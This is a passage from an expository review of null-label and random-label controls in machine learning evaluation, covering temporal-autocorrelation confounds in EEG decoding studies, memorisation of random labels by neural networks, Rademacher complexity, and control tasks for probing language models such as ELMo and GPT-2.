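For four recordings with two measurements each, the share is (1 + 3)/8, or one half, so a straight line through the origin can reproduce eight of the 16 possible labellings. If there are no more recordings than measurements, the share is 1, and the classifier can learn any labelling, including a meaningless one. The share falls to one half when there are twice as many recordings as measurements.

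Shulman also simulated recordings with 20 measurements. One differed slightly between the two classes, and the best possible accuracy on new recordings was about 65%. The other 19 were unrelated to the class but differed from recording to recording. In the table below, the second column gives the result of Cover's formula for these 19 measurements. The last two columns give the accuracy of a random forest, averaged over the two classes.

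| Recordings | Labellings a linear classifier can learn | Accuracy, segments split at random | Accuracy, whole recordings held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| 8 | 100% | 99.8% | 60.8% |
| 16 | 100% | 99.5% | 51.5% |
| 32 | 86% | 98.5% | 50.2% |
| 64 | 0.04% | 97.2% | 54.3% |

The formula shows that the linear classifier's ability to memorise collapses later than Shulman describes. Shulman places the collapse at the point where recordings outnumber measurements, but a linear classifier can still learn 86% of labellings with 32 recordings and 19 measurements. The share falls to one half only at 38 recordings. A random forest is not limited to flat boundaries, so it continued to memorise well beyond that point. Collecting more recordings made the held-out scores steadier but barely reduced the inflation from splitting segments at random.

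Cover's formula gives the number of labellings a classifier can learn. It can predict accuracy on individual segments only if each segment lies close to the point for its recording. Shulman estimates that the real drone data have about 20 measurements for eight recordings, so a linear classifier could learn any labelling of the recordings. The theory therefore predicts a near-perfect score, but macro-F1 was 0.74. A likely reason is that segments from different recordings overlap. This is more plausible than Shulman's explanation, the flexibility of the random forest, because flexibility should make memorising easier.

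The 72-picture data also combine ample capacity with noisy examples. Each response consists of 3,968 measurements, from 124 electrodes at 32 moments. If the average responses to the 72 pictures are not specially aligned, a linear classifier can separate any set of them from the rest. But single responses are noisy, and the best of the 14 classifiers identified the set only 19.5% of the time.

Some data sets have too few recordings for a clean test. The drone data include only one recording without a drone, so when Shulman held out whole drone recordings to test drone detection, segments of the drone-free recording still had to appear in both the training and test data. The AUC was 0.985 with segments split at random and 0.978 with drone recordings held out. The detector could still recognise the drone-free recording in the second test, so the small difference is not evidence that it works.

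## Labels laid over continuous recordings

Brain recordings change slowly even when a person sees nothing new. Electrode contacts shift, people move and get tired, and some brain rhythms grow stronger or weaker over several minutes. As a result, nearby moments in a recording resemble each other. Researchers call this resemblance *temporal autocorrelation* and measure it by correlating the signal at time t with the signal at time t + τ, for a range of delays τ.

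A classifier can use temporal autocorrelation to infer when a sample was recorded. This matters most in a *block design*, where the experimenter shows all the pictures of one class in a row, then all the pictures of the next. Each class then has its own stretch of time, so the classifier can predict the class from the recording time.

Spampinato and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, used a block design with photographs from 40 classes, such as pandas and pianos. Six people each saw 50 pictures per class, for half a second each, and a ten-second blank screen followed each block. The classifier identified the class with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for chance.

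Suppose the voltage at one electrode rises steadily by 1 microvolt per minute. It rises by 0.42 microvolts during a 25-second block and by another 0.17 during the blank screen, so no two blocks share a voltage. A single reading therefore identifies the block and its class. Real drift is noisier and both rises and falls, but the recordings had 128 electrodes, so a classifier has many chances to find a difference between blocks.

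The data split made this easy to exploit. Spampinato and colleagues put 80% of the pictures in the training data, so every test picture came from a block that also supplied training pictures. If they split each block in the same proportions, a test picture in the middle of a block had about a 97% chance of having a training picture right before or after it.

### Block labels on randomly ordered pictures

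Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, reanalysed these recordings. They reduced each response to a single reading per electrode, taken at a random moment, and the original type of classifier still scored 92.9%. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over several hundred milliseconds, so a classifier that relied on it should have lost accuracy. Removing frequencies below 14 Hz, which include the slow drift, cut accuracy from about 93% to 32.4%. Spampinato and colleagues had described such a filter in their paper, but they told Li and colleagues that this was a misprint and that they had not used it.

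In the version published in 2021, Li and colleagues recorded six new viewers. Each saw the same 2,000 pictures both in blocks and in random order, with the same timing. The researchers gave block labels to the random-order recordings, one label for each group of 50 mixed pictures.

*Confounds in the Data*, a comment Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues published later in 2021, lists the results for all six viewers. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across viewers for a support vector machine (SVM) and a small neural network called a 1D CNN. Chance accuracy is 2.5%.

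| Order of pictures and labels | SVM, unfiltered | 1D CNN, unfiltered | 1D CNN, slow drift filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, true classes | 99.9–100% | 72.3–99.5% | 37.8–70.5% |
| Random order, true classes | 2.5–3.6% | 2.2–3.6% | 2.1–2.9% |
| Random order, block labels | 99.8–100% | 94.5–100% | 19.2–84.1% |

On the filtered data, the 1D CNN averaged 53.4% for true classes shown in blocks and 53.3% for meaningless block labels. Filtering did stop the SVM from recognising the blocks in most viewers, so a filter's effect depends on the classifier.

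### The original researchers' reply

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, accepted that slow drift had inflated the original 82.9% but argued that most of the remaining accuracy was real. A newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, reached 48.8% on the original recordings using only frequencies between 55 and 95 Hz. They thought activity this fast was unlikely to carry information about time over many seconds.

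They also tested their classifiers on the blank screens between blocks. A classifier that recognises time should assign a blank screen to the class just before or after it. Two of the 40 classes therefore count as correct, so chance is 5%. The classifiers scored between 3.8% and 9.1%.

Palazzo and colleagues next recorded six people looking at pictures in random order. Accuracy on the true classes was 2.1% to 3.0%, which is chance level, as Li and colleagues had found. Accuracy on block labels was 5.1% to 11.4%, far below Li and colleagues' figures. Palazzo and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 2.5%, but they showed each person 1,000 pictures in blocks of 50, or 20 blocks. If each block had its own label, chance was 5%, and accuracy exceeded it by even less than they reported.

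They blamed the difference on how Li and colleagues had run their experiment:

- **Session length and breaks.** Li and colleagues recorded for more than 23 minutes and did not report any breaks. Palazzo and colleagues say that attention fades within about eight minutes, which would leave little in the signal except drift.
- **Training a separate classifier for each person.** Spampinato and colleagues had pooled all six viewers. Drift differs from person to person, so Palazzo and colleagues expected pooling to force a classifier to learn something more general.
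- **Random order without pauses.** The brain may still be processing one picture when the next appears. Viewers may also pay less attention to a picture's class when the classes are mixed.

Palazzo and colleagues say their sessions lasted about four minutes, but that excludes the blank screens. Including the blank screens, each session lasted 350 seconds, or nearly six minutes. This is still much shorter than 23 minutes, and participants also rested between sessions.

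Time and class were still confounded despite the breaks, because each of the four sessions contained ten classes that appeared in no other session. A classifier that recognised only the session and then guessed among its ten classes would be right 10% of the time, four times the chance level.

The argument about pooling is weaker. Palazzo and colleagues cite evidence that EEG can identify individuals with 95% to 100% accuracy, so a pooled classifier could first identify the person and then use that person's drift. In their own results, pooling does not reliably help. The table compares the two research groups' results after similar filtering, which kept frequencies of about 14 to 70 Hz.

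| Recordings and training | Classifier | Blocks, true classes | Random order, block labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, each person separately | 1D CNN | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, each person separately | 1D CNN | 33.5% | 19.6% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, pooled | 1D CNN | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, each person separately | EEG-ChannelNet | 22.0% | 8.9% |
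| Palazzo and colleagues, pooled | EEG-ChannelNet | 40.5% | 15.8% |

Pooling lowered the 1D CNN's accuracy on block labels, as Palazzo and colleagues expected, but it raised the accuracy of EEG-ChannelNet, the network that produced the 48.8%, from 8.9% to 15.8%. When they added a strong artificial drift to their recordings, pooling again lowered the 1D CNN's accuracy on block labels, from 47.2% to 3.0%, and raised EEG-ChannelNet's, from 52.1% to 71.9%.

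The gap between 40.5% and 15.8% is the best evidence in the reply. If drift were equally strong in both experiments, the gap would suggest that something besides drift helped the classifier. But the random-order recordings also had half as many pictures per person and took place in one session, so a classifier had less training data and no differences between sessions to use.

Inattention could explain why nobody could decode the true classes from randomly ordered pictures, but that would not be evidence that the block-design classifiers were decoding pictures, because their test pictures came from the same blocks as their training pictures. A person who sees 50 dogs in a row may well have dogs in mind for the whole 25 seconds, and EEG might detect this. But with only one block per class, nobody can distinguish the effect of thinking about dogs from the drift during that block.

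### More pictures and new block orders

Ahmed and colleagues' comment includes a test that does separate the two. Five of Li and colleagues' viewers had completed the block design twice, with the classes in the same order. A classifier trained on one run and tested on the other could not use neighbouring moments from the same block. Without filtering, the SVM's accuracy ranged from 2.2% to 40.5% across viewers.

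One viewer also completed a third run with the classes in a different order. When Ahmed and colleagues trained on one of the first two runs and tested on the third, or the reverse, nearly all the classifiers fell to about chance, and the highest score was 6.7%. The SVM had scored 27.7% between this viewer's first two runs, which had the same order, so it seems to have learned how long after the start of a run each class appeared. This is good evidence that the classifiers used time, but it comes from one person.

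In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues write that the EEG signal "encodes a clock". They tested whether a classifier with more data could decode the true classes without using this clock. One man looked at 40,000 pictures in random order, 1,000 from each of 40 classes, over ten sessions. The best classifier, EEGNet, reached 7.0% accuracy, reliably above the chance level of 2.5%. EEG-ChannelNet scored 2.5%. Accuracy had stopped improving by the time the researchers had used half the data.

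This experiment met some of Palazzo and colleagues' objections. Each picture appeared for two seconds, with a one-second pause before the next, and the researchers saw a clear average visual response in all 100 runs. In a pilot with the original rapid timing, the viewer had found paying attention difficult and tedious, which supports Palazzo and colleagues' concern. But each new run still lasted more than 20 minutes, and the experiment tested only one person, which is too few to establish a general limit.

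Ahmed and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that classifying objects from single EEG responses is infeasible with standard methods. In the 72-picture experiment, where the pictures also appeared in random order, classifiers identified six broad categories with up to 43% accuracy on new pictures, compared with 16.7% by chance. But an accuracy of 7.0% on 40 classes makes it hard to accept 48.8% from a block design as a measure of what EEG reveals about pictures.

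Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023) took a later analysis that had supported EEG-ChannelNet and repeated it on a large data set without the confound. They reject the method in their title, *Still an Ineffective Method With supertrials/ERPs*. Jeffrey Siskind co-wrote every critical paper described so far in this dispute, so evidence from another laboratory is particularly useful.

### Ten watermelons

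Xu and colleagues provided such evidence with their recordings from ten watermelons. They laid the class labels of three published experiments over these recordings and over EEG from ten people listening to speech. Their formula has the same form as the earlier sum over groups, but it also allows for a real response to the stimulus. Let x be a sample of EEG, y its class label and z the unbroken stretch of recording that it comes from. Then:

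p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, z) p(z | x) dz

The formula averages over the stretches that the sample might come from. The factor p(z | x) is the probability that sample x comes from stretch z, and p(y | x, z) is the probability of label y for that sample if it does. A watermelon does not respond to pictures, so once the stretch is known, the sample reveals nothing more about the label. The first factor then becomes p(y | z):

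p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | z) p(z | x) dz

Each stretch has one label, so p(y | z) is either 0 or 1. Suppose a classifier gives a sample a 60% chance of coming from stretch 3, 30% from stretch 4 and 10% from stretch 7. If stretches 3 and 7 have the label "left" and stretch 4 has the label "right", the probability of "left" is 60% + 10% = 70%. Accuracy should be at chance for samples from stretches that were absent from training.

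Xu and colleagues trained a separate simple neural network for each watermelon and each person. They first split the samples randomly into training and test sets, then held out whole stretches of recording where the layout allowed it.

| Copied experiment | Chance | Watermelons, random split | Watermelons, stretches held out | Speech listeners, random split | Speech listeners, stretches held out |
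|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures: 40 classes, 40 stretches | 2.5% | 88.8% | Not possible | 69.8% | Not possible |
| Emotions: 4 classes, 40 stretches | 25% | 88.7% | 24.7% | 74.4% | 25.3% |
| Direction of attention: 2 classes, 8 stretches | 50% | 82.7% | 50.0% | 93.3% | 59.3% |

The picture layout has only one stretch per class, so Xu and colleagues held out whole watermelons instead, and accuracy fell to 2.46%. The 59.3% for speech listeners is weak evidence of anything above chance, because it comes from only ten people and has a standard error of about four points.

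The network identified stretches more accurately than classes. In the emotion layout, it matched watermelon samples to the correct one of 40 stretches 97.0% of the time, but reached only 88.7% accuracy when trained on the four class labels. Giving each sample the class label of its predicted stretch would have produced at least 97.0% accuracy. LDA showed the same pattern on the arbitrary picture sets, probably for the same reason.

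The same flaw can affect systems that reconstruct what someone saw. Xu and colleagues trained an image generator on the watermelon recordings, paired with the pictures from the copied experiment. An image classifier choosing among 50 classes assigned the generated picture to the correct class 26.8% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

### What the watermelons settle

The watermelon results show that such high accuracy does not require a brain response to the pictures. The 88.8% is higher than the 82.9% that Spampinato and colleagues originally reported. Inattention cannot explain the result, because a watermelon is not capable of attention.

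These results also weaken two of Palazzo and colleagues' main arguments. The first was that activity between 55 and 95 Hz is too fast to carry slow drift. Using that band alone, Xu and colleagues' network scored 42.2% on the watermelon recordings and 61.6% on those from the speech listeners, compared with 48.8% for EEG-ChannelNet on the original pictures. A rhythm can complete dozens of cycles a second while its strength changes over minutes. Among the speech listeners, Xu and colleagues found that the strength of these rhythms stayed correlated over long delays at every frequency they measured.

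For the watermelons, long-lasting correlations were mostly below 8 Hz and around 50 Hz, the frequency of mains electricity. It is therefore unclear how the network reached 42.2% using only the 55 to 95 Hz band. Imperfect filtering may have let some mains interference through.

The second argument was that pooling people prevents a classifier from using drift. Xu and colleagues trained a single network on several watermelons and tested it on other samples from the same watermelons. It scored 80.6%, and a network trained the same way on people listening to speech scored 68.9%.

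Xu and colleagues ran another test that resembles the blank-screen test but gave the opposite result. They trained a network on 34 of the 40 stretches and tested it on samples from the other six. It assigned these samples to a neighbouring stretch 79% of the time for recordings from watermelons and 78% for recordings from people listening to speech. Random guesses among 34 labels would do so about 6% of the time. Xu and colleagues used all frequencies in this test, while Palazzo and colleagues had removed those below 5 Hz, where drift is strongest. Palazzo and colleagues' classifiers had also not been trained on blank-screen recordings, so their low scores may partly reflect the difference between looking at pictures and looking at nothing.

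The watermelon recordings don't show how much drift Spampinato and colleagues' recordings contained. Xu and colleagues used different equipment and ran their copy of the picture experiment as a single stretch of about 23 minutes, without the rests between sessions. The original viewers' brain responses to the pictures may also have helped the classifiers, but a score of 48.8% is not evidence of this because drift alone can produce it. To detect such a response, researchers would need to record several blocks of each class in varying orders and hold out whole blocks for testing.

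*The impacts of temporal autocorrelations on EEG decoding* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a journal article that appears to be a later version of the watermelon study.

### Invented tasks in resting brain scans

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested statistical software for functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been performing tasks on a made-up timetable. Any brain activity that the software linked to these tasks was therefore a false positive. Across about three million group analyses, common software packages should have reported a false positive 5% of the time, but in some settings they did so up to 70% of the time. The rates were highest for tests that look for clusters of active points. The main cause was incorrect assumptions in the software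 about how neighbouring points in the brain vary together, rather than correlation over time. Permutation tests generally kept the rate close to 5%. This false-positive rate differs from the measure used by Xu and colleagues, which was how accurately a classifier predicts meaningless labels.

### Recent studies of attention, speech and handwriting

Researchers still divide continuous stretches of EEG between training and test data, especially when they try to decode which voice a person is listening to. In these experiments, a listener usually attends to one side for a whole trial of a minute or more, so a classifier can get the label right by recognising the trial.

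In *CoupleFlow*, sharing trials between training and test data raised accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points, while sharing only stories raised it by at most 2.0. The researchers found no sign that the EEG in the NJU data set followed the sound over time. They conclude that accuracy within NJU trials can come only from how they split the data.

*NEUROTOKEN* (2026) examines the published code of several attention decoders. The code for one, DARNET, trains on the first 90% of each trial and tests on the last 10%. The samples overlap, so those on either side of the boundary share half their EEG. The code also uses the labels of all the trials to choose combinations of electrodes before splitting the data. To detect both faults, a null-label control would need to assign labels by trial, before the code chooses the electrode combinations.

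Holding out trials may not be enough if the order of conditions is also predictable. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Overestimated performance of auditory attention decoding caused by experimental design* that earlier work had discussed the risks of data splitting but not those of experimental design. They recorded new data without a block design, using electrodes on the scalp and in the ears, so they could compare the two.

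The same problem can arise in other tasks. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* warns that slow drift could reveal the experimental condition in one public data set with a block design. Similarly, Schroeder et al. (2025) note that systems that monitor a person's mental state can score too high if the evaluation ignores dependence over time.

A classifier's mistakes can also suggest that it is relying on when a recording was made. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines a data set in which people wrote all their repetitions of a letter in the same part of the session. The classifier often confused letters adjacent in the alphabet, such as f and g, even when they involve different hand movements. If people wrote the letters in alphabetical order, they also wrote these letters close together in time. The researchers treat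 the confusion as a sign of a possible confound. Applying block labels to recordings in which people wrote the letters in random order would test for it more directly.

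## Memorisation: random labels and probes of neural networks

Memorising pictures or people can spoil a test of what else a classifier has learned, but sometimes researchers want to measure memorisation itself. Random labels are useful for this because a model can learn them only by memorising them.

### Fitting random labels

In 2016, researchers usually explained why neural networks do well on new data by pointing to the design of the networks or to regularisation, the techniques that discourage overfitting. Zhang and colleagues challenged both explanations by giving every photograph in CIFAR10 a random class and training standard networks on the result, with the same settings as for the real classes. These are their results without regularisation:

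| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

Training took only slightly longer with random labels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels, and about 90% with regularisation. Networks could even learn random labels for images of pure noise.

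The perfect training scores reflect the network's capacity to memorise labels, not a fault in the evaluation. The test images' labels were drawn at random separately, so memorising the training labels did not help the network predict them. A sound pipeline with a large enough network should therefore produce perfect training scores and chance-level test scores.

A network can memorise a dataset with relatively few parameters. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d measurements each. That is about 102,000 parameters for CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each. The smallest network in the table has twelve times as many. The proof establishes only that suitable parameter values exist, but ordinary training found them in the experiments.

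Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted all the training labels, and accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The same network could therefore learn what cats look like and also memorise the wrong labels given to some cat images.

Networks trained on random labels still learn something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that were first trained on randomly labelled CIFAR10 images and then retrained on new images. The first round sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it. It can help because the network's parameters line up with the main directions in which the images vary, which don't depend on the labels.

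### Rademacher complexity

Statisticians had a measure of how well a model can fit random labels long before these experiments. Let H be the set of all the functions a model can compute, each of which labels every input +1 or −1. For n inputs x₁ to xₙ, flip a coin n times to get random signs σ₁ to σₙ. The *Rademacher complexity* is the best fit to the random signs that any function in H achieves, averaged over all possible coin flips:

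R(H) = E[ sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here sup means the highest value over all functions h in H, and E is the average over the signs. A function that gets a fraction a of the signs right contributes a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1. The fit is therefore 1 if every sign is right and 0 if half are.

Suppose H contains only two functions, "always +1" and "always −1", and there are four inputs. In two of the 16 possible sign patterns, all four signs are equal, so one of the functions fits perfectly and the best fit is 1. In eight patterns, three signs are equal and the best fit is 0.5. In the other six, the signs are evenly split and the best fit is 0. The complexity is the average of these best fits, (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/16, or 0.375. With 100 inputs, it falls to about 0.08. A model that can learn any labelling has a complexity of 1.

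The measure matters because it limits how far a model's error on new data can exceed its training error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies:

error on new data ≤ training error + R(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.018. The complexity of the two-function model is then about 0.004, so its error on new data should be at most 2.2 percentage points above its training error. For a model with a complexity of 1, the formula only limits the error to below 102%.

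Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted random labels almost perfectly, so the complexity of similar two-class networks should be close to 1, and the formula gives no useful limit. The complexity is also the same whether the network trains on real or random labels, so it cannot explain why one network scores 86% on new images and the other 10%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if the networks could effectively learn only simple functions, their training and test error would have to be close together. Random labels force test error up, so training error would have to be high too, but it was close to zero.

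Researchers cannot calculate the complexity of a large network exactly, because they cannot search all the functions it can compute. They can train it on random labels and measure how well it fits them, but a poor fit may only mean that training failed. For example, Zhang and colleagues' AlexNet did not learn the random labels when trained with weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps parameters small.

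### Measuring memorisation during ordinary training

Training on random labels shows how much a network can memorise, but not how much it memorises when the labels are real. Becker, Konrad and colleagues measure this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* by giving each training image a random label as well as its real one. They attach an extra layer, called a head, that learns to predict the random label from the network's internal activity. The rest of the network learns only from the real labels.

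They tried this with a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. There were 100,000 possible random labels, so a guess would be right 0.001% of the time. By the end of training, the head predicted the assigned label correctly for about 70% of the images. The network never learned from the random labels, so the head must have relied on differences in how the network's last layer represented individual training images.

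The head itself has considerable capacity. The network describes each image with 768 numbers, so a head with 100,000 outputs has about 77 million weights. Becker and colleagues therefore froze the network at various stages of training and trained a new head each time. The head could not learn the labels from an untrained network. With a trained network, it scored close to zero on the first layer's activity and higher on later layers. Training the network thus made a large difference, but the 70% still depends on the choice of head. In tests with only ten possible labels, a head with an added hidden layer recovered the labels of many more images than a single-layer head did, so scores are comparable only between heads of the same kind.

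Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever the head succeeded. On ImageNet, the penalty reduced memorisation and raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, a much smaller dataset, it reduced memorisation but lowered test accuracy. When they trained on part of ImageNet, the penalty helped only if they kept a large share of the images. They suggest that memorising individual images is useful when there are few examples of a kind, because a new image may resemble one of them.

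Penalising the last layer also moved some of the memorisation to earlier layers. Heads on the second to sixth of the twelve layers became better at predicting the random labels. A low score at one layer is therefore not evidence that the whole network has stopped memorising.

### A random tag for every word

Random labels can also test a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. Suppose a probe predicts the part of speech of each word in a sentence with high accuracy. The network's activity may encode the part of speech, or it may only identify the word, with the probe learning from its training data that "dog" is usually a noun.

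Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how easily a probe can do the second. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. Their procedure was:

1. Run ELMo on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-labelled grammar, and save the numbers for each word.
2. Train a probe on 39,832 of the sentences to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word has.
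3. Draw a random tag for each distinct word and use it wherever that word occurs. "Run" might become an adverb in every sentence, for example.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the random tags.
5. Score both probes on new sentences, and subtract the accuracy on random tags from the accuracy on real tags. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

The second probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Suppose 3% of the words in the new sentences were absent from training and the most common tag covered 13% of words. A probe that had memorised every training word's tag would get the familiar 97% right. If it guessed the most common tag for the rest, it would get 13% of those right, for a total accuracy of 97.4%.

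Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with probes that have one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table also includes two attempts to make the probes memorise less. Because of rounding, some selectivities differ by 0.1 from the difference between the accuracies.

| Probe | Version | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
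| One hidden layer | Default | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | Default | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear | Dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer | Dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Two hidden layers | Dropout | 97.4% | 94.1% | 3.4 |
| Linear | Restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

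Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random tags. The small gain on the real task could therefore come from the probe's greater ability to memorise words. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, and Cover's formula suggests why. With the 1,024 numbers that ELMo produces for each word, a linear classifier can learn half of all two-way divisions of about 2,000 unaligned points, and a few thousand common words make up most English text.

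### Making probes memorise less

Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple. It lowered the linear probe's accuracy on random tags, but slightly raised that of the probes with hidden layers. It may have helped because it discourages a probe from fitting details of individual sentences. Even on random tags, such details don't help, because the probe has to recognise the same word in a new sentence.

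Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten worked much better. With one hidden layer, accuracy on random tags fell by 12.2 points and accuracy on real tags by only 0.1. Ten units seem to be enough to separate parts of speech, but not to memorise unrelated tags for thousands of words. Training on fewer sentences also increased selectivity, probably because a probe has to see a word to memorise its tag, but can learn what nouns have in common from a sample of them.

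Hewitt and Liang's second task was to predict each word's grammatical parent, such as the verb that a noun is the subject of. The null version randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules: its parent is always itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the null task, so its selectivity was −0.7.

That negative number is not evidence that ELMo lacks information about sentence structure, because the two tasks differ in difficulty. In the real task the probe must find the right word among all those in the sentence, while in the null task it must remember one of three rules for each word. There is therefore no reason to expect zero selectivity to mark the point where a probe stops detecting grammar. It is safer to compare the selectivities of different probes or layers on the same pair of tasks.

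The paper's text gives a selectivity of 16.7 for the bilinear probe, the simplest default probe on this task, but its table gives 6.6. The 16.7 figure is for the version with dropout.

### Comparing layers

Several studies had found that probes predict parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word representations but combined them at random. The table shows their linear probe's results. The random-tag accuracies follow from the other two columns.

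| Source of the activity | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first layer is 0.6 points better on the real tags and 6.0 points better on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggest that this layer may just make individual words easier to recognise. Recognising the word helps a lot with the real task, because most words are usually used as one part of speech.

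On the real tags, the probe is 96.6% accurate with the second layer, only 0.3 points more than with the untrained network. But words are much harder to recognise from the second layer's activity, so the probe probably relied on something other than word identity. Training may therefore have taught this layer more about parts of speech than the small difference in accuracy suggests.

These results support the explanation but do not prove it. A probe that can memorise words may not do so when it trains on the real tags. To find out what a probe trained on the real tags uses, researchers would have to test it on words absent from its training data, or on words used in an unusual way.

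### Should a probe be bad at memorising?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They define the goal of probing as estimating *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the network's activity R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

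I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activity, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. H(T | R) is unknown, but a probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, can fall below it only through sampling noise. Subtracting this error from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activity carries about the tag.

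In their English data, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. A probe of BERT, another language model, reduces it to 0.23 bits, so BERT's activity contains at least 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech. A weaker probe that left 0.50 bits would lower this minimum to 3.11 bits for the same model. Choosing a less accurate probe because it is more selective therefore gives a worse estimate.

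Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people learning a language have to memorise its words. They point out that the best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity means choosing a probe that is bad at learning one.

Hewitt and Liang's probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name instead of a singular one. Their linear probe made this mistake less often. They suspect that the larger probe combined separate signs of a name and a plural in a way that ELMo does not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe made fewer mistakes overall, so a researcher who uses the simpler one is more likely to misjudge what the network has learned.

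Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's activity contains exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, as long as different sentences never produce identical activity. The same proof covers an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct, so the total information cannot show what a network has learned. But researchers usually use probes to find out whether a network has made the grammar easy to read, and the answer depends on how powerful the probe is.

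Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation, which they call ease of extraction, and say that it still needs a rigorous definition. Their own measurements show that it is hard to avoid, since in practice they also measured what a probe could extract. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same numbers in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activity contains at least as much information about the tags as fastText's fixed numbers. But their estimate for BERT was lower than for fastText in six of eleven languages, because the probes had limited data to learn from.

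Selectivity is one rough way to describe this, and it is best reported alongside accuracy. A researcher who chooses a probe for its selectivity alone could miss real information. On the grammatical-parent task, for example, Hewitt and Liang's most accurate probes had hidden layers, but the bilinear probe was more selective.

### Randomising the network instead of the labels

A different null keeps the real labels and replaces the trained network with one that has random parameters. If a probe does as well on the random network as on the trained one, its accuracy is not evidence that the network learned anything in training. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) used both nulls on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters.

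They compared two ordinary probes with a method that uses no separate classifier. This method adds a learned series of numbers, called a prefix, to the start of GPT-2's input, so that GPT-2 itself produces the part of speech. The table gives the accuracy for real part-of-speech tags and for one random tag per word. Always choosing the most common tag would score 12.6% on the real tags and 6.6% on the random ones.

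| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

The prefix looks like the worst of the three methods by selectivity on the trained network, where it scores 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the probe with hidden layers and 40.8 for the linear probe. But it looks best on the random network, where it barely does better than always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns very little by itself.

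Li, Cotterell and Sachan trace the conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe itself could learn the random tags. If so, accuracy on random tags should not depend on the network, but for the probe with hidden layers it fell from 69.6% to 45.7% when the network was random. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the network's activity as well as on the probe.

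Selectivity therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe. This does not undermine Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, which relies on that dependence. The random tags measure how well a particular probe can recognise words from a particular layer, not how much the probe could memorise in general.

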